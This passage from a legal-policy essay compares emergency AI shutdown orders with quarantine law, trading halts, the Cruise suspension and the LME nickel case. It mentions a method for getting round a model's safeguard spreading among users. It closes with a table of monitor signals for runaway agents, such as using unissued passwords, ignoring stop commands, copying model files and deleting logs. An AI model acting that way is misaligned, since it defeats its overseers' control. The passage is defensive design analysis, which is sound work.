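On 24 October, 22 days after the accident, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless vehicles with immediate effect. It found that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, the video it saw at a meeting on 3 October ended before the dragging, and it received the full recording only on 13 October. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Lawyers the company later hired concluded that employees had tried to play the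 full video over a poor internet connection but had not told the officials about the dragging.

Half of the 22 days had therefore passed before the department had the crucial evidence. A judge would not have helped much on 3 October, because he or she would have relied on the same incomplete account. The department then took another 11 days to act on the full recording, which was ample time for a short hearing.

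Because Cruise needed permits, the department could stop the driverless service without shutting down the company. Cruise could still test its cars in California with a human safety driver on board. But the suspension had no expiry date. Two days after the order, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. The suspension was still in force when General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business on 10 December 2024, 413 days after the order. Cruise did not challenge the suspension in court, so no judge ruled on it. The company had good reason not to sue, since it needed the department's approval to return and the evidence about the video would have been embarrassing.

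### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy acted faster against ChatGPT, although the incident was already over. On 20 March 2023, a software fault showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. OpenAI took the service offline that day to fix it. On 30 March, the president of Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The president used an urgent procedure that did not require a hearing, and the order took effect at once.

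OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy. Unlike Anthropic, it could use location to identify most of the affected users, so people elsewhere kept their access.

The order mentioned the March fault, but it mainly concerned practices that had gone on for months. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data, did not properly inform the people concerned, and did not check users' ages. These may have been serious violations, but they were not getting much worse by the hour, and waiting a week or two for a hearing would probably have added little harm. On those facts, Italy had a weaker claim to urgency than California, even though it acted in less than half the time.

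The order did give OpenAI a prompt opportunity to respond, with 20 days to explain what it would do. On 11 April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the restriction, including clearer information for users and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, 29 days after the order. It could have challenged the order in an Italian court but negotiated instead. The Garante later fined the company €15 million, and OpenAI challenged that decision in a Rome court, but no court ruled on the shutdown itself.

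## What public-health orders show about reviewing restrictions as they continue

Cruise's suspension lasted more than a year, and by then the evidence behind it was old. A restriction that was justified when it was imposed can later become unjustified. In *Chastleton v. Sinclair* (1924), the Supreme Court held that a law that depends on an emergency may cease to be valid when the emergency ends. The case concerned rent controls that Congress had imposed on Washington, D.C., during a housing shortage.

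Health authorities regularly face this problem when they confine a named person who may be infectious or restrict everyone in an area. Courts examine an order against a named person sooner and more closely than an area-wide order, and two tax cases help explain why. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the Supreme Court required a hearing for landowners whom the city had charged individually for paving a street. In *Bi-Metallic v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), it required none when Colorado raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent. Justice Holmes reasoned that rulemakers cannot hear everyone a rule affects, and that large groups are protected by their power over the rulemakers.

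A person alone in quarantine has no such power but can petition for habeas corpus, a procedure in which a court makes the government justify a detention. Federal law normally gives the government three days to answer. A judge can also assess the facts more easily, because a doctor can testify about one patient's exposure and symptoms.

### Federal quarantine and the Perryman case

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) can quarantine someone without asking a judge. It must serve a written order within 72 hours of apprehending the person, under a rule it added in 2017. *Mandatory reassessment of a Federal order for quarantine, isolation, or conditional release* (eCFR, 2017) then gives the agency another 72 hours to reassess the order and consider less restrictive alternatives. The official who issued the order cannot do the reassessment. A person could therefore spend six days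 in quarantine before a second official has to review the case.

After that, the person can request a medical review under eCFR's *Medical review of a Federal order for quarantine, isolation, or conditional release*. The agency must arrange it "as soon as practicable", with no fixed deadline. The reviewer hears evidence but can only recommend a result. The person must show significant new facts to reopen the matter. A court becomes involved only if the person sues.

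Angela Perryman went through this process in 2026. She had been a passenger on a cruise ship where a hantavirus outbreak killed three people. On 11 May she arrived at a federal quarantine unit in Nebraska for what officials described as a voluntary stay. On 18 May, after she tried to leave, they served her with an order to stay until the end of the month. NPR's *American passenger feels 'betrayed' by federal order to stay in hantavirus quarantine* (2026) reports that this was the second time in about half a century that the federal government had ordered quarantine. Officials later extended her confinement to 21 June, the end of the 42 days in which symptoms might appear.

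Perryman wanted to finish her quarantine in Florida, but the state refused to keep her under the round-the-clock surveillance that federal officials demanded. On 11 June the medical reviewer, Michael Bell, recommended letting her go home with one remote check a day, which he considered "adequate to protect public health" (*Kennedy orders woman to stay in hantavirus quarantine, despite CDC recommendation*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Four days later Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. continued the quarantine. His order did not respond to the details of Bell's nine-page report (McPhillips, *RFK Jr. orders passenger from hantavirus-stricken cruise to remain in quarantine*). A department spokeswoman said that without proper monitoring by Florida, the quarantine protected Perryman and her community.

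The rule requires quick reassessment, but it did not lead to a quick independent decision. The final decision came 28 days after the first order and six days before the quarantine was due to end. Perryman could have sought habeas corpus earlier, but an ordinary suit against the agency would probably have had to wait for that decision.

Lawrence Gostin, a public-health lawyer who helped shape the federal rules, changed his assessment as the quarantine went on. In May he told NPR that the evidence for the CDC was "very strong". In June he said that keeping Perryman in Nebraska was "an egregious violation" of her rights (Swenson and Stobbe, 2026, *RFK Jr. overrules experts to keep hantavirus cruise ship passenger in quarantine*). These positions are consistent, because by June she had gone five weeks without symptoms and the experts at her review had accepted home monitoring.

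The risk that an exposed person is infected can fall substantially after a few weeks without symptoms, as an invented example shows. Suppose 50 of 1,000 exposed passengers are infected, and 40 of them would fall ill within 21 days. After three weeks, 960 passengers are still well, and 10 of them are infected. Each one's chance of being infected has fallen from 5 percent to about 1 percent without any testing. If officials thought a 3 percent risk was enough to justify confinement, the order would have been justified at first but not for the passengers still well after three weeks.

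None of the people monitored in the United States developed the disease, according to CDC (2026). Officials could not have known this in May, so it doesn't prove the quarantine was unnecessary. But when a reporter asked for the scientific basis of round-the-clock surveillance, the CDC official at the briefing gave none.

### Judges who decide first

In England, a magistrate must approve a public-health restriction on a person before it begins. Under Part 2A of the *Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984*, a local council applies to a justice of the peace, a magistrate who is usually a volunteer without a law degree. The magistrate must find that the person is or may be infected, that the infection could cause significant harm, and that the order is necessary to reduce the risk to others. The magistrate can then order measures ranging from health monitoring to detention in hospital, including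 a ban on working or trading. To detain or isolate someone for more than 28 days, the council must ask for an extension.

In urgent cases, the magistrate can make the order without notifying the person. The *Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984* also lets an "affected person", who may be someone other than the patient, such as a parent, apply to change or end the order. An AI law could similarly let a hospital that relied on a withdrawn model ask for its own access to be restored.

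Maine also requires a judge's approval, as it discovered during the Ebola epidemic of 2014. Kaci Hickox, a nurse, had been treating patients in Sierra Leone. The dispute moved quickly once it reached court:

- Friday 24 October: Hickox landed in New Jersey, where officials detained her without a court order.
- Monday 27 October: New Jersey let her travel to Maine by private transport after 24 hours without symptoms.
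- Wednesday 29 October: She announced that she would not stay in home quarantine.
- Thursday 30 October: Maine asked a court to restrict her. A temporary order that night kept her out of public places, inside the town of Fort Kent and at least three feet from other people, according to Janis, Katersky and Lupkin (2014), in *Kaci Hickox Doesn't Need to be Quarantined While She Awaits Hearing*.
- Friday 31 October: Judge Charles LaVerdiere replaced those terms. Hickox had to accept daily monitoring, coordinate her travel with officials and report any symptoms, but she could go where she liked.
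- Monday 3 November: She agreed to follow the milder order for another week, as Courthouse News' *Another Week of Ebola Monitoring in Maine* reported, so the hearing planned for Tuesday was unnecessary.
- Monday 10 November: The 21-day incubation period ended. She had not become ill.

Maine had to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence, a high standard but lower than the one for criminal convictions. The judge found that the state had not proved the need for a stricter order (Sanchez, Shoichet and Karimi, 2014, *Maine Judge Rejects Quarantine for Nurse Kaci Hickox*). He also wrote that people were acting out of a fear that was "not entirely rational" (Associated Press, 2014).

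Dexter argues in *Mayhew V. Hickox* that the standard of proof was too high to protect the public and that the judge could have restricted Hickox further. But Dexter also explains that people with Ebola are not contagious until they have symptoms. Daily monitoring therefore dealt with most of the danger, so the judge probably struck the right balance.

| | US federal quarantine | England, Part 2A | Maine |
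|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the order | CDC | Magistrate | Judge |
| What the authorities must show | Reasonable belief that the person is infected | Possible infection, significant harm, and necessity | Clear and convincing evidence of a public-health threat |
| When a judge or magistrate first examines it | Only if the person sues | Before it takes effect | Before it takes effect |

Hickox's dispute with New Jersey, where no judge had approved the detention, took far longer. She sued in 2015, and the parties settled in 2017. The state paid no damages but agreed to give people in quarantine more rights, including the right to a lawyer.

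### Restrictions on whole populations

Courts have sometimes struck down mass quarantines quickly. In late May 1900, San Francisco quarantined about twelve blocks of Chinatown because of bubonic plague. Jew Ho, a grocer in the quarantined area, sued, and in *Jew Ho v. Williamson* (1900) a federal court ended the quarantine on 15 June, less than three weeks after it began.

Judge William Morrow objected that the city had drawn the boundary to leave out buildings occupied by white people and enforced the quarantine only against Chinese residents. He also thought that confining thousands of people together would spread infection among them. Officials could still isolate the houses where they found plague.

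The judge was right about the discrimination, but he also wrote that if the question had been his to decide, the doctors' testimony would have led him to find that San Francisco had no plague. The city did have plague, and more than 100 people died of it by 1904. A court can reliably notice that an order treats similar people differently even when it cannot reliably judge the danger. A judge reviewing an AI order might likewise see that it restricts one company but not a competitor with an equally capable model, yet struggle to say how dangerous either model is.

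Five years later, in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Supreme Court upheld a smallpox vaccination requirement by seven votes to two. Governments have relied on the decision ever since. Henning Jacobson had refused the vaccination, which Cambridge, Massachusetts, required of its residents, and a court had fined him $5. The Supreme Court held that judges should step in only if a health measure has no real or substantial relation to public health or plainly violates constitutional rights. Dexter notes that the Court left room to intervene in "arbitrary and oppressive" cases but did not define them.

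Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, *Jacobson* helped states win court challenges to their restrictions. In *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom* (May 2020), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 not to block California's limits on church attendance. Chief Justice Roberts cited *Jacobson* and wrote that unelected judges, who lack expertise in public health, should not second-guess officials while the facts are changing.

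The result changed in *Roman Catholic Diocese v. Cuomo* (November 2020). New York's governor had limited religious services to 10 people in "red" zones and 25 in "orange" ones, while many shops in the same areas had no limit. The Court blocked the limits by five votes to four, 50 days after the governor announced them. It applied strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The limits failed this test because they applied even to churches with 500 or more seats, and New York could have tied attendance to the size of the building.

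By then the governor had moved the churches' areas into a zone with milder restrictions. Roberts, dissenting, saw no need to rule. The majority replied that the governor could reclassify the areas at any time and the churches might miss services before a court could act. Legion could have cited this reasoning to argue that its suit over Fable 5 should continue.

Time and new evidence do not fully explain the change. Justice Barrett had replaced Justice Ginsburg between the two cases, and the New York limits were stricter than California's. Tyler (2023), in *Judicial Review in Times of Emergency*, asks whether the Court changed its approach to emergencies or only its view of the merits. Roberts's votes offer some evidence that time mattered. In February 2021 he voted to block California's complete ban on indoor worship, writing that deference "has its limits".

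In England, the 1984 act covers both kinds of order. It sends individual cases to a magistrate but lets ministers restrict the whole population by regulation. Ministers used this power for the first lockdown on 26 March 2020. They had to review the restrictions every 21 days, and the regulations would lapse without Parliament's approval, but no judge had to approve them. Simon Dolan, a businessman, challenged the regulations in May. The Court of Appeal upheld the minister's power to make them on 1 December, 250 days after the lockdown began and almost five months after the regulations had ended.

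### The dispute over suspending ordinary review

In April 2020, a federal appeals court relied on *Jacobson* to let Texas apply its ban on non-urgent medical procedures to most abortions. In response, Lindsay Wiley and Stephen Vladeck argued in *Coronavirus, Civil Liberties, and the Courts* (2020) that courts should not suspend ordinary constitutional tests during a crisis.

They point out that suspension assumes a short emergency, and nobody knew how long the pandemic would last. They also think suspension is unnecessary because the ordinary tests already account for urgency. A compelling need to save lives can justify an otherwise unlawful restriction. Their greatest concern is that an independent court may be the only institution able to resist an executive that goes too far. They cite *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), in which the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans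 from the West Coast.

The best reply comes from an earlier book on national security, *Terror in the Balance* (2007) by Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule. They argue that speed and secret information matter more in an emergency, while judges become even less able to tell a necessary measure from an excessive one, so strict review would block good measures along with bad ones. They accept that officials make mistakes in a panic, but argue that judges can panic too and may overturn decisions that were right. Judge Morrow's doubts about the plague support that concern.

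This reply is most convincing in the first hours or days, when an official may know things that a judge has no time to learn. Wiley and Vladeck's point about duration is also weaker against an order that lapses after three days. But the official's advantage in knowledge soon shrinks, so the reply supports starting with a low standard of proof and raising it over time, as suggested earlier for AI orders, rather than suspending the ordinary tests.

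Expiry dates help only if judges do not treat them as a reason to wait. The CDC banned many evictions in September 2020 to slow the spread of COVID-19. When landlords asked the Supreme Court to lift the ban in June 2021, Justice Kavanaugh agreed that the agency had exceeded its powers but cast the deciding vote to leave the ban in place because it would end in a few weeks. The CDC issued a slightly narrower ban three days after the old one expired, and the Court ended it on 26 August, almost a year after the first ban began.

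### How often challengers won

In *Constitutional Challenges to Public Health Orders in Federal Courts During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022), Kenny Mok and Eric Posner studied federal cases from the start of the pandemic to January 2022. Courts blocked public-health orders in about 14 percent of the cases. Religious challengers did better than others.

The low overall rate does not measure how many of the orders were lawful. Courts may have deferred too much, or the pandemic may have attracted many weak lawsuits. The study also covers only constitutional claims, so it omits cases like the landlords' challenge, which succeeded because the CDC lacked the power it claimed. An AI developer's best argument may well be that the government lacks the power it claims, as it was in the dispute over Fable 5.

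The outcome also depended heavily on the judge. In *Free Exercise Partisanship* (2022), Zalman Rothschild examined federal court rulings on religious challenges to pandemic restrictions. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents never sided with the challengers. Republican appointees sided with them 66 percent of the time, and Trump appointees 82 percent. Few people have such settled views about AI shutdowns yet, but a legislature that expects such views to develop could assign emergency cases to panels of three judges drawn at random.

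### Germany's emergency brake

In April 2021 Germany enacted a federal statute, known as the emergency brake, that applied restrictions automatically based on infection rates, without a decision by any official. A night-time curfew, limits on private meetings and other restrictions took effect in a district two days after its seven-day rate had exceeded 100 new infections per 100,000 residents for three days in a row. They ended two days after the rate had stayed below 100 for five working days in a row. Local authorities only announced that the district had crossed the threshold. The statute expired on 30 June.

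Before the emergency brake statute, local authorities had imposed their own curfews, and administrative courts could review them quickly. A court in Lower Saxony suspended the Hanover region's curfew within a week of its start because officials had not shown that it was necessary. Under the statute, residents had no local decision to challenge, so they had to argue before the Federal Constitutional Court that the statute itself was invalid.

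That court refused to suspend the curfew in early May. On 19 November 2021, 142 days after the statute had expired, it upheld the curfew and the limits on meetings. Where scientists disagreed, it allowed the legislature to choose among reasonable assessments of the evidence. It also gave weight to the statute's short duration and to its restrictions applying only in districts with high infection rates. The challengers complained that automatic restrictions had deprived them of effective protection by the courts, but the judges found that the constitution allowed such restrictions and that complaints made directly to their court gave sufficient protection.

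An automatic rule prevents an official from exaggerating the danger in a particular case or targeting a disliked company. But it also prevents anyone from considering unusual facts. If a single factory outbreak pushed a district over the German threshold, a judge could not excuse everyone else from the curfew for that reason.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Each day of quarantine provides new evidence about whether a person is infected, because they either stay well or fall ill, but a model that is offline provides no such evidence about its danger. If two weeks pass without harm after a shutdown, the model may have been harmless or the shutdown may have worked, so a court reviewing the order would need someone to test the model in isolation. A legislature could require the agency to begin those tests at once and let it renew the order only if the results still showed a danger.

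The risk from a model also has no known course. It may fall when the developer repairs a safeguard, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, or rise when a method for getting round the safeguard spreads among users. Judges have no equivalent of the 42-day limit for hantavirus to help them decide when the risk has passed. An expiry date on an AI order would therefore be a deadline for the agency to justify keeping the order in place, not an estimate of when the danger would end.

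The idea of less restrictive alternatives transfers more easily from public-health orders to AI shutdown orders. The Commerce Department's decision to let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June was roughly comparable to home quarantine, because it kept the riskier uses under control while restoring some of the benefit. A judge could have asked on the first day why the department had not started with that arrangement.

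The number of people involved is the hardest difference to deal with. An order against one developer looks like an order against a named person, so under *Londoner* the developer has a good claim to a hearing. But the order can also affect millions of users, as a lockdown does. Those users have no right to be heard, and those who live abroad cannot vote against the officials responsible. The developer may also have reasons to settle that its users don't share. It cannot use habeas corpus, since nobody has detained it, so it must rely on the slower *Mathews* balancing test for property. Unless a statute gives users a way to be heard, an AI shutdown could receive the light review of a population-wide order without the political accountability that is supposed to justify it.

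Germany's approach would at least treat all developers alike, but it needs a number that both sides accept. Health authorities can count infections and stock exchanges can read prices, but nobody has an equally accepted measure of how dangerous an AI model is.

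## Fixing the trigger in advance, as stock exchanges do

A US stock exchange can halt trading about a second after a crash begins, without asking a judge, because regulators set the trigger years earlier. Even though they had share prices to measure, regulators changed the thresholds three times in the first 24 years.

### How the US halts work

US exchanges use market-wide circuit breakers, which stop trading in all listed shares when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls a set percentage below the previous day's close. The levels are 7, 13 and 20 percent, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022), an order of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets. If the index closed at 5,000, these rules would apply the next day:

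| Fall | Index level | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | 4,650 | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13 percent | 4,350 | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20 percent | 4,000 | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Suppose the index falls to 4,650 at 10:00 a.m. Trading stops until 10:15, and the exchanges then hold auctions to restart each share. If the index recovers to 4,700 and drops to 4,650 again, trading continues, because the 7 and 13 percent levels can each cause only one halt a day. The exchanges recalculate the levels every night, so after a close at 4,700, the first halt the next day would come at 4,371. The rule therefore halts trading in a sudden crash but not in one spread over several days. The market could fall 6 percent a day for five days and lose 27 percent without a halt.

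Each stock also has its own price band, set around its average price over the previous five minutes, and exchanges block trades outside it. The version the SEC approved in 2012 allowed 5 percent either way for stocks in the main indexes and 10 percent for others, according to Retirement Income Journal's *The SEC approves new circuit breakers to control market volatility* (2012). A stock in a main index that had averaged $100 could trade between $95 and $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. The SEC made the bands permanent in April 2019, according to the Federal Register (2020).

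### Challenging the rule before anyone uses it

The exchanges write these rules, but the SEC must publish each proposal, invite comments and decide whether to approve it. The New York Stock Exchange asked to make the current circuit breakers permanent on 2 July 2021, and the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2021) opened the proposal to comment two weeks later. Nobody commented, but the SEC objected that the proposal did not provide for checking whether the design still suited the market or require the exchange to take part in tests. The exchange added both provisions, and the SEC approved the rule on 16 March 2022, 257 days after the request. Anyone harmed by such an approval has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

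The SEC can shorten this process. The SEC (2012) approved the final amendments setting the current thresholds while inviting comments on them, although people had already commented on an earlier version. But nearly eight years passed before a crash first reached those thresholds, which was long enough for a court to hear a challenge at ordinary speed.

An AI rule could go through the same steps. Developers could argue in advance about whether, for example, an unapproved internet connection justifies pausing a model. Courts sometimes refuse to hear a challenge until an agency has applied its rule to someone. But in *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), the Supreme Court let drug companies challenge a labelling rule before anyone enforced it, because the dispute was purely legal and obeying the rule would have cost them money immediately. Once the AI rule was settled, a judge in an emergency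 would mainly have to decide whether the connection had occurred.

### Thirty years of changing the numbers

The first circuit breakers followed the crash of October 1987. From 1988, trading stopped for an hour if the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 250 points (then 12 percent), and for two hours if it fell 400 (then 19 percent). By July 1996 share prices had risen so much that the same drops were only 4.5 and 7 percent. The SEC approved higher triggers of 350 and 550 points in 1997, but a fall of about 7 percent set off both halts on 27 October that year, and the industry thought that too small a fall to justify stopping trading. In 1998 the SEC switched to percentages, with the first halt at 10 percent.

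A fixed number in an AI law can become outdated in the same way. If a law covers every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing, it will cover more and more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper.

The 10 percent threshold was too high to halt trading during the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the market fell 9 percent and rebounded within minutes. Some shares briefly traded for a cent, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. A smaller safeguard, which paused the main S&P 500 futures contract in Chicago for five seconds, may have helped. The contract's price began to recover soon after trading resumed, though many individual shares kept falling for several minutes. The SEC responded to the crash by approving the lower thresholds and the price bands.

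On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital reactivated old code on one of its servers. While handling 212 customer orders, the software made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Automatic emails about an error went out before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the servers where it was working.

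The market-wide circuit breakers could not help because the overall market hardly moved. Knight needed an automatic limit on its own trading. The SEC already required brokers to have such controls, and it fined Knight $12 million in 2013. Knight's case is probably the closest market precedent for a runaway AI agent, since no official or judge could have intervened in time. If the losses built up evenly, a limit that cut Knight off after five minutes would have saved about $410 million.

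The current circuit breakers first stopped the market in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, with halts on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. They worked well mechanically. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading on time, though exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 options trades that went through after the halts began.

It is less clear whether the halts calmed the market. The New York Stock Exchange concluded that they did, because prices fluctuated less afterwards. The SEC considered this evidence inconclusive. Three of the four halts came at or near the opening, so there was no earlier trading that day to compare with, and prices normally settle as the day goes on. The SEC found no sign that the halts did harm.

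### Whether an approaching halt speeds up selling

China's experience was much worse. From January 2016, a 5 percent fall in its main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. The index hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and again on 7 January. That day, it fell 5 percent within about 13 minutes of the opening and reached 7 percent about two minutes after trading resumed. Officials suspended the rule that night.

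They partly blamed a magnet effect, in which people sell faster as a halt approaches because they fear being unable to sell later. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam had set out the theory in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2003), David Cho and colleagues found some evidence for it in Taiwan, which limited how far a share could move in a day. Prices there accelerated as they neared the upper limit, but there was only weak evidence that they did so near the lower limit. In 2016 an SEC advisory subcommittee pointed to China and suggested raising the first US threshold from 7 to 10 percent.

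A working group of exchanges and industry advisers found no magnet effect in March 2020. On 11 March the S&P 500 fell as much as 6.07 percent, then turned around before reaching the 7 percent threshold for a halt. On the four days with halts, the index fell further after trading resumed, to lows between 8 and 12.2 percent below the previous close. Those lows had no obvious connection with either the 7 percent threshold or the next one at 13 percent.

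This is weak evidence, because where prices settle after a halt shows little about how fast people were selling before it. On 16 March trading halted one second after the opening, so there was hardly any time to observe selling as prices neared the threshold. A better test would compare selling just short of a threshold with selling during equally large falls when no halt was near.

The design of the halts probably matters too. China's thresholds were only two percentage points apart, and the second closed the market for the day, so sellers had good reason to hurry once trading resumed after the first. The first two US thresholds are six points apart, and each pauses trading only briefly. Similarly, an attacker who expected an AI system to go offline indefinitely would have more reason to use stolen passwords immediately than one who expected a ten-minute pause.

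### The SEC's ten-day power

The SEC can also suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten days if it believes the public interest and the protection of investors require it. It does not have to hold a hearing or wait for the price to fall by a set amount.

The US Supreme Court limited this power in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Sloan* (1978). Samuel Sloan owned 13 shares in Canadian Javelin. Between April 1975 and May 1976, the SEC issued 37 consecutive orders suspending trading in the company's shares, beginning when Canadian police investigated their alleged manipulation. An earlier series of orders had lasted almost 14 months. Sloan argued the case himself and won without a dissenting vote.

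In *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Sloan*, the SEC said it reconsidered the need for a suspension every ten days. The Court replied that ten days was the maximum for any "single set of circumstances", and that the same statute required notice and an opportunity for a hearing before longer measures. The SEC could suspend trading again if it discovered a different scheme. Justice Blackmun agreed with the result but was less sure that Congress had ruled out all renewals, since Congress had known about the practice.

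With a ten-day limit of this kind, the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have ended on 22 June 2026 instead of 30 June, unless officials had found something new. They would probably have had to show a different bypass rather than reassess the one Amazon had reported. But *Sloan* interprets the wording of one statute, so a legislature that wants the same protection for AI developers would need to write it into the law.

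*Sloan* could also help customers keep a case alive after an order ends. The Court held that the case was not moot, although no suspension remained when it ruled. It noted the company's record of trouble and that the SEC might suspend other shares Sloan owned. A business that relies on several AI models could similarly argue that the government might restrict any of them.

### Nickel trading on 8 March 2022

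The London Metal Exchange had automatic price bands for nickel, and its chief executive could also suspend trading at his discretion. On 8 March 2022, staff switched off the bands, and the suspension came more than two hours after he concluded that the market was disorderly.

Nickel for delivery in three months had closed at $28,919 a tonne on Friday 4 March and $48,078 on Monday 7 March, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised fears of shortages. Investigators later found that a short squeeze was also driving the price. Several traders, including the Chinese company Tsingshan, had bet that nickel would fall and now had to buy it to limit their losses, which pushed the price even higher. The Court of Appeal's *Elliott Associates v The London Metal Exchange* (2024) gives the London times of what followed on Tuesday:

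- 04:49: With the price at about $60,000, operations staff suspended the price bands.
- 05:50: Matthew Chamberlain, the chief executive, had woken, checked the price and concluded that the market had become disorderly.
- 06:08: The price peaked at $101,365.
- 08:15: The exchange suspended nickel trading.
- 09:00: Chamberlain and at least 24 other executives met for 52 minutes to decide what to do about the morning's trades.
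- 12:05: The exchange cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight.

The market reopened on 16 March.

The executives cancelled the trades because they feared a chain of defaults. The exchange's clearing house guarantees every trade and collects deposits from member firms as prices move. At $80,000 a tonne, the clearing house would have had to collect $19.75 billion by 9 a.m., and it expected at least five members to default. It would then have had to buy nickel to close the defaulting members' positions, driving the price up and causing more defaults.

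The executives considered letting the trades stand while basing deposits on Monday's closing price, which would have required only $570 million. But the clearing house would then have guaranteed trades at up to $100,000 with deposits based on $48,000. They also rejected changing the prices of the trades, because the traders had never agreed to the new prices.

The cancelled trades were worth an estimated $12 billion, according to Fountain Court's *Court of Appeal upholds dismissal of claims for nickel trading losses* (2024). Elliott, a US hedge fund that was selling nickel that morning, put its lost profit at about $456 million. The trading firm Jane Street claimed about $15 million, according to The Independent's *US hedge fund loses £360m legal challenge against London Metal Exchange*. Both asked the court to review the cancellation as it would review a public authority's decision, since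 the exchange has regulatory duties. They also claimed damages for violation of their right to property.

Elliott Associates and Jane Street lost in the High Court in *Elliott Associates v The London Metal Exchange* (2023), 631 days after the exchange cancelled their nickel trades. *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades* (Tobin and Desai, 2023) quotes Jane Street's response that an exchange should cancel trades only with "rigorous analysis and utmost consideration". Elliott appealed and lost again on 7 October 2024, 944 days after the cancellation.

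### How the judges treated a decision made in hours

The High Court had given the exchange wide discretion over whom to consult. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that a court must decide for itself whether a procedure was fair and must closely examine any claim that there was no time to hear people.

They then accepted the exchange's explanation. A meeting open to every affected trader would have taken much of the day, while the clearing house remained short of deposits. The 08:15 notice had also warned that the exchange might reverse the morning's trades, so traders had nearly four hours to object. Elliott could not identify anything it might have said in that time that would have changed the decision.

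The judges were more lenient about gaps in Chamberlain's knowledge. He did not know why the price had risen, exactly when the market had become disorderly, or that his own staff had switched off the price bands. The Court of Appeal held that a judge should fault an authority for not inquiring further only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough to decide. An enormous price rise with no economic or political explanation was sufficient. Lord Justice Males called it "a once in a generation event" (Tobin and Onstad, *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit*).

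An official who shuts down an AI system within hours could expect an English court to be similarly lenient about facts the official did not yet know. But the exchange had announced at 08:15 that it was considering cancellation, and it had a good reason not to wait another day. An official who gave no warning, or who had time to hear the developer but didn't, would be in a weaker position.

The High Court rejected both property claims. It ruled that Elliott's trades had not yet become contracts of sale. Jane Street's trades had, but the rules had always allowed the exchange to cancel them. A customer of an AI service might lose for the same reason as Jane Street if its contract lets the developer suspend the service.

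### The fine for switching off the price bands

The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), examined the exchange's preparations instead of the decision to cancel. In its *Final Notice* (2025), the FCA fined the exchange £9,245,900, three years after the event. Junior staff in Hong Kong, who ran the market overnight, had learned to use the price bands to catch typing errors. When traders confirmed that they meant to buy at very high prices, the staff saw it as their job to let the trades through.

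Managers in London knew on Monday evening that a further rise could cause defaults, but they did not brief the night team or tell it to call them. Email alerts went to inboxes that nobody monitored overnight. In the 79 minutes after the bands were switched off, the price rose by more than $41,000. The FCA concluded that part of this rise was faster than the bands, as originally designed, would have allowed.

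The exchange replied that the FCA had not found that the bands could prevent the underlying disorder, according to Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025). The exchange has since limited daily price moves to 15 percent, which would have capped nickel at about $55,290 on 8 March. But traders who had bet on lower prices would still have needed to buy, and the FCA agreed that large private positions outside the exchange were the main cause of the rise.

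The judges considered the suspension of the bands irrelevant to whether the cancellation was lawful, so they largely did not examine this failure. A court reviewing an AI shutdown may likewise uphold it without asking why the agency or the developer was so badly prepared. A regulator could learn of such failures sooner if the law required a senior person to approve any decision to switch off a safeguard and to report it the same day.

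### Signals that could trigger an AI pause

Menon (2026), in *Clarity Before Crisis*, argues that Congress should define the trigger, scope and duration of financial emergency powers in advance, so that officials can act with confidence and courts can check whether the trigger was met. One model is the Defense Production Act. Before controlling the civilian distribution of a material, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot be met otherwise without seriously disrupting the market. Menon accepts that officials would no longer be free to act when a trigger is not met.

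The Court of Appeal took nearly the opposite view in the nickel case, suggesting that it might be undesirable to define exceptional circumstances at all. Both approaches have a place in an AI law. A measured event could trigger a short automatic pause, while an official who feared something the rule did not cover could ask a judge to approve a discretionary order.

Industrial plants already work partly in this way. Feldgoise and colleagues note that automatic safety systems halt processes at refineries and chemical plants when they detect hazardous conditions. For AI, monitors could look for several kinds of event:

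| Signal | What a monitor could record | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | An agent uses a password nobody gave it, or reaches the internet from a closed test | Someone set its permissions wrongly |
| Failure to stop | An agent is still acting a set time after a stop command | A slow network |
| Unapproved copying | The model's files appear on a machine outside an approved list | A routine backup |
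| Tampering with records | Log entries disappear | A software fault |
| Exceeding a limit | An agent spends, trades or deletes more than a set amount | An unusually large but legitimate task |

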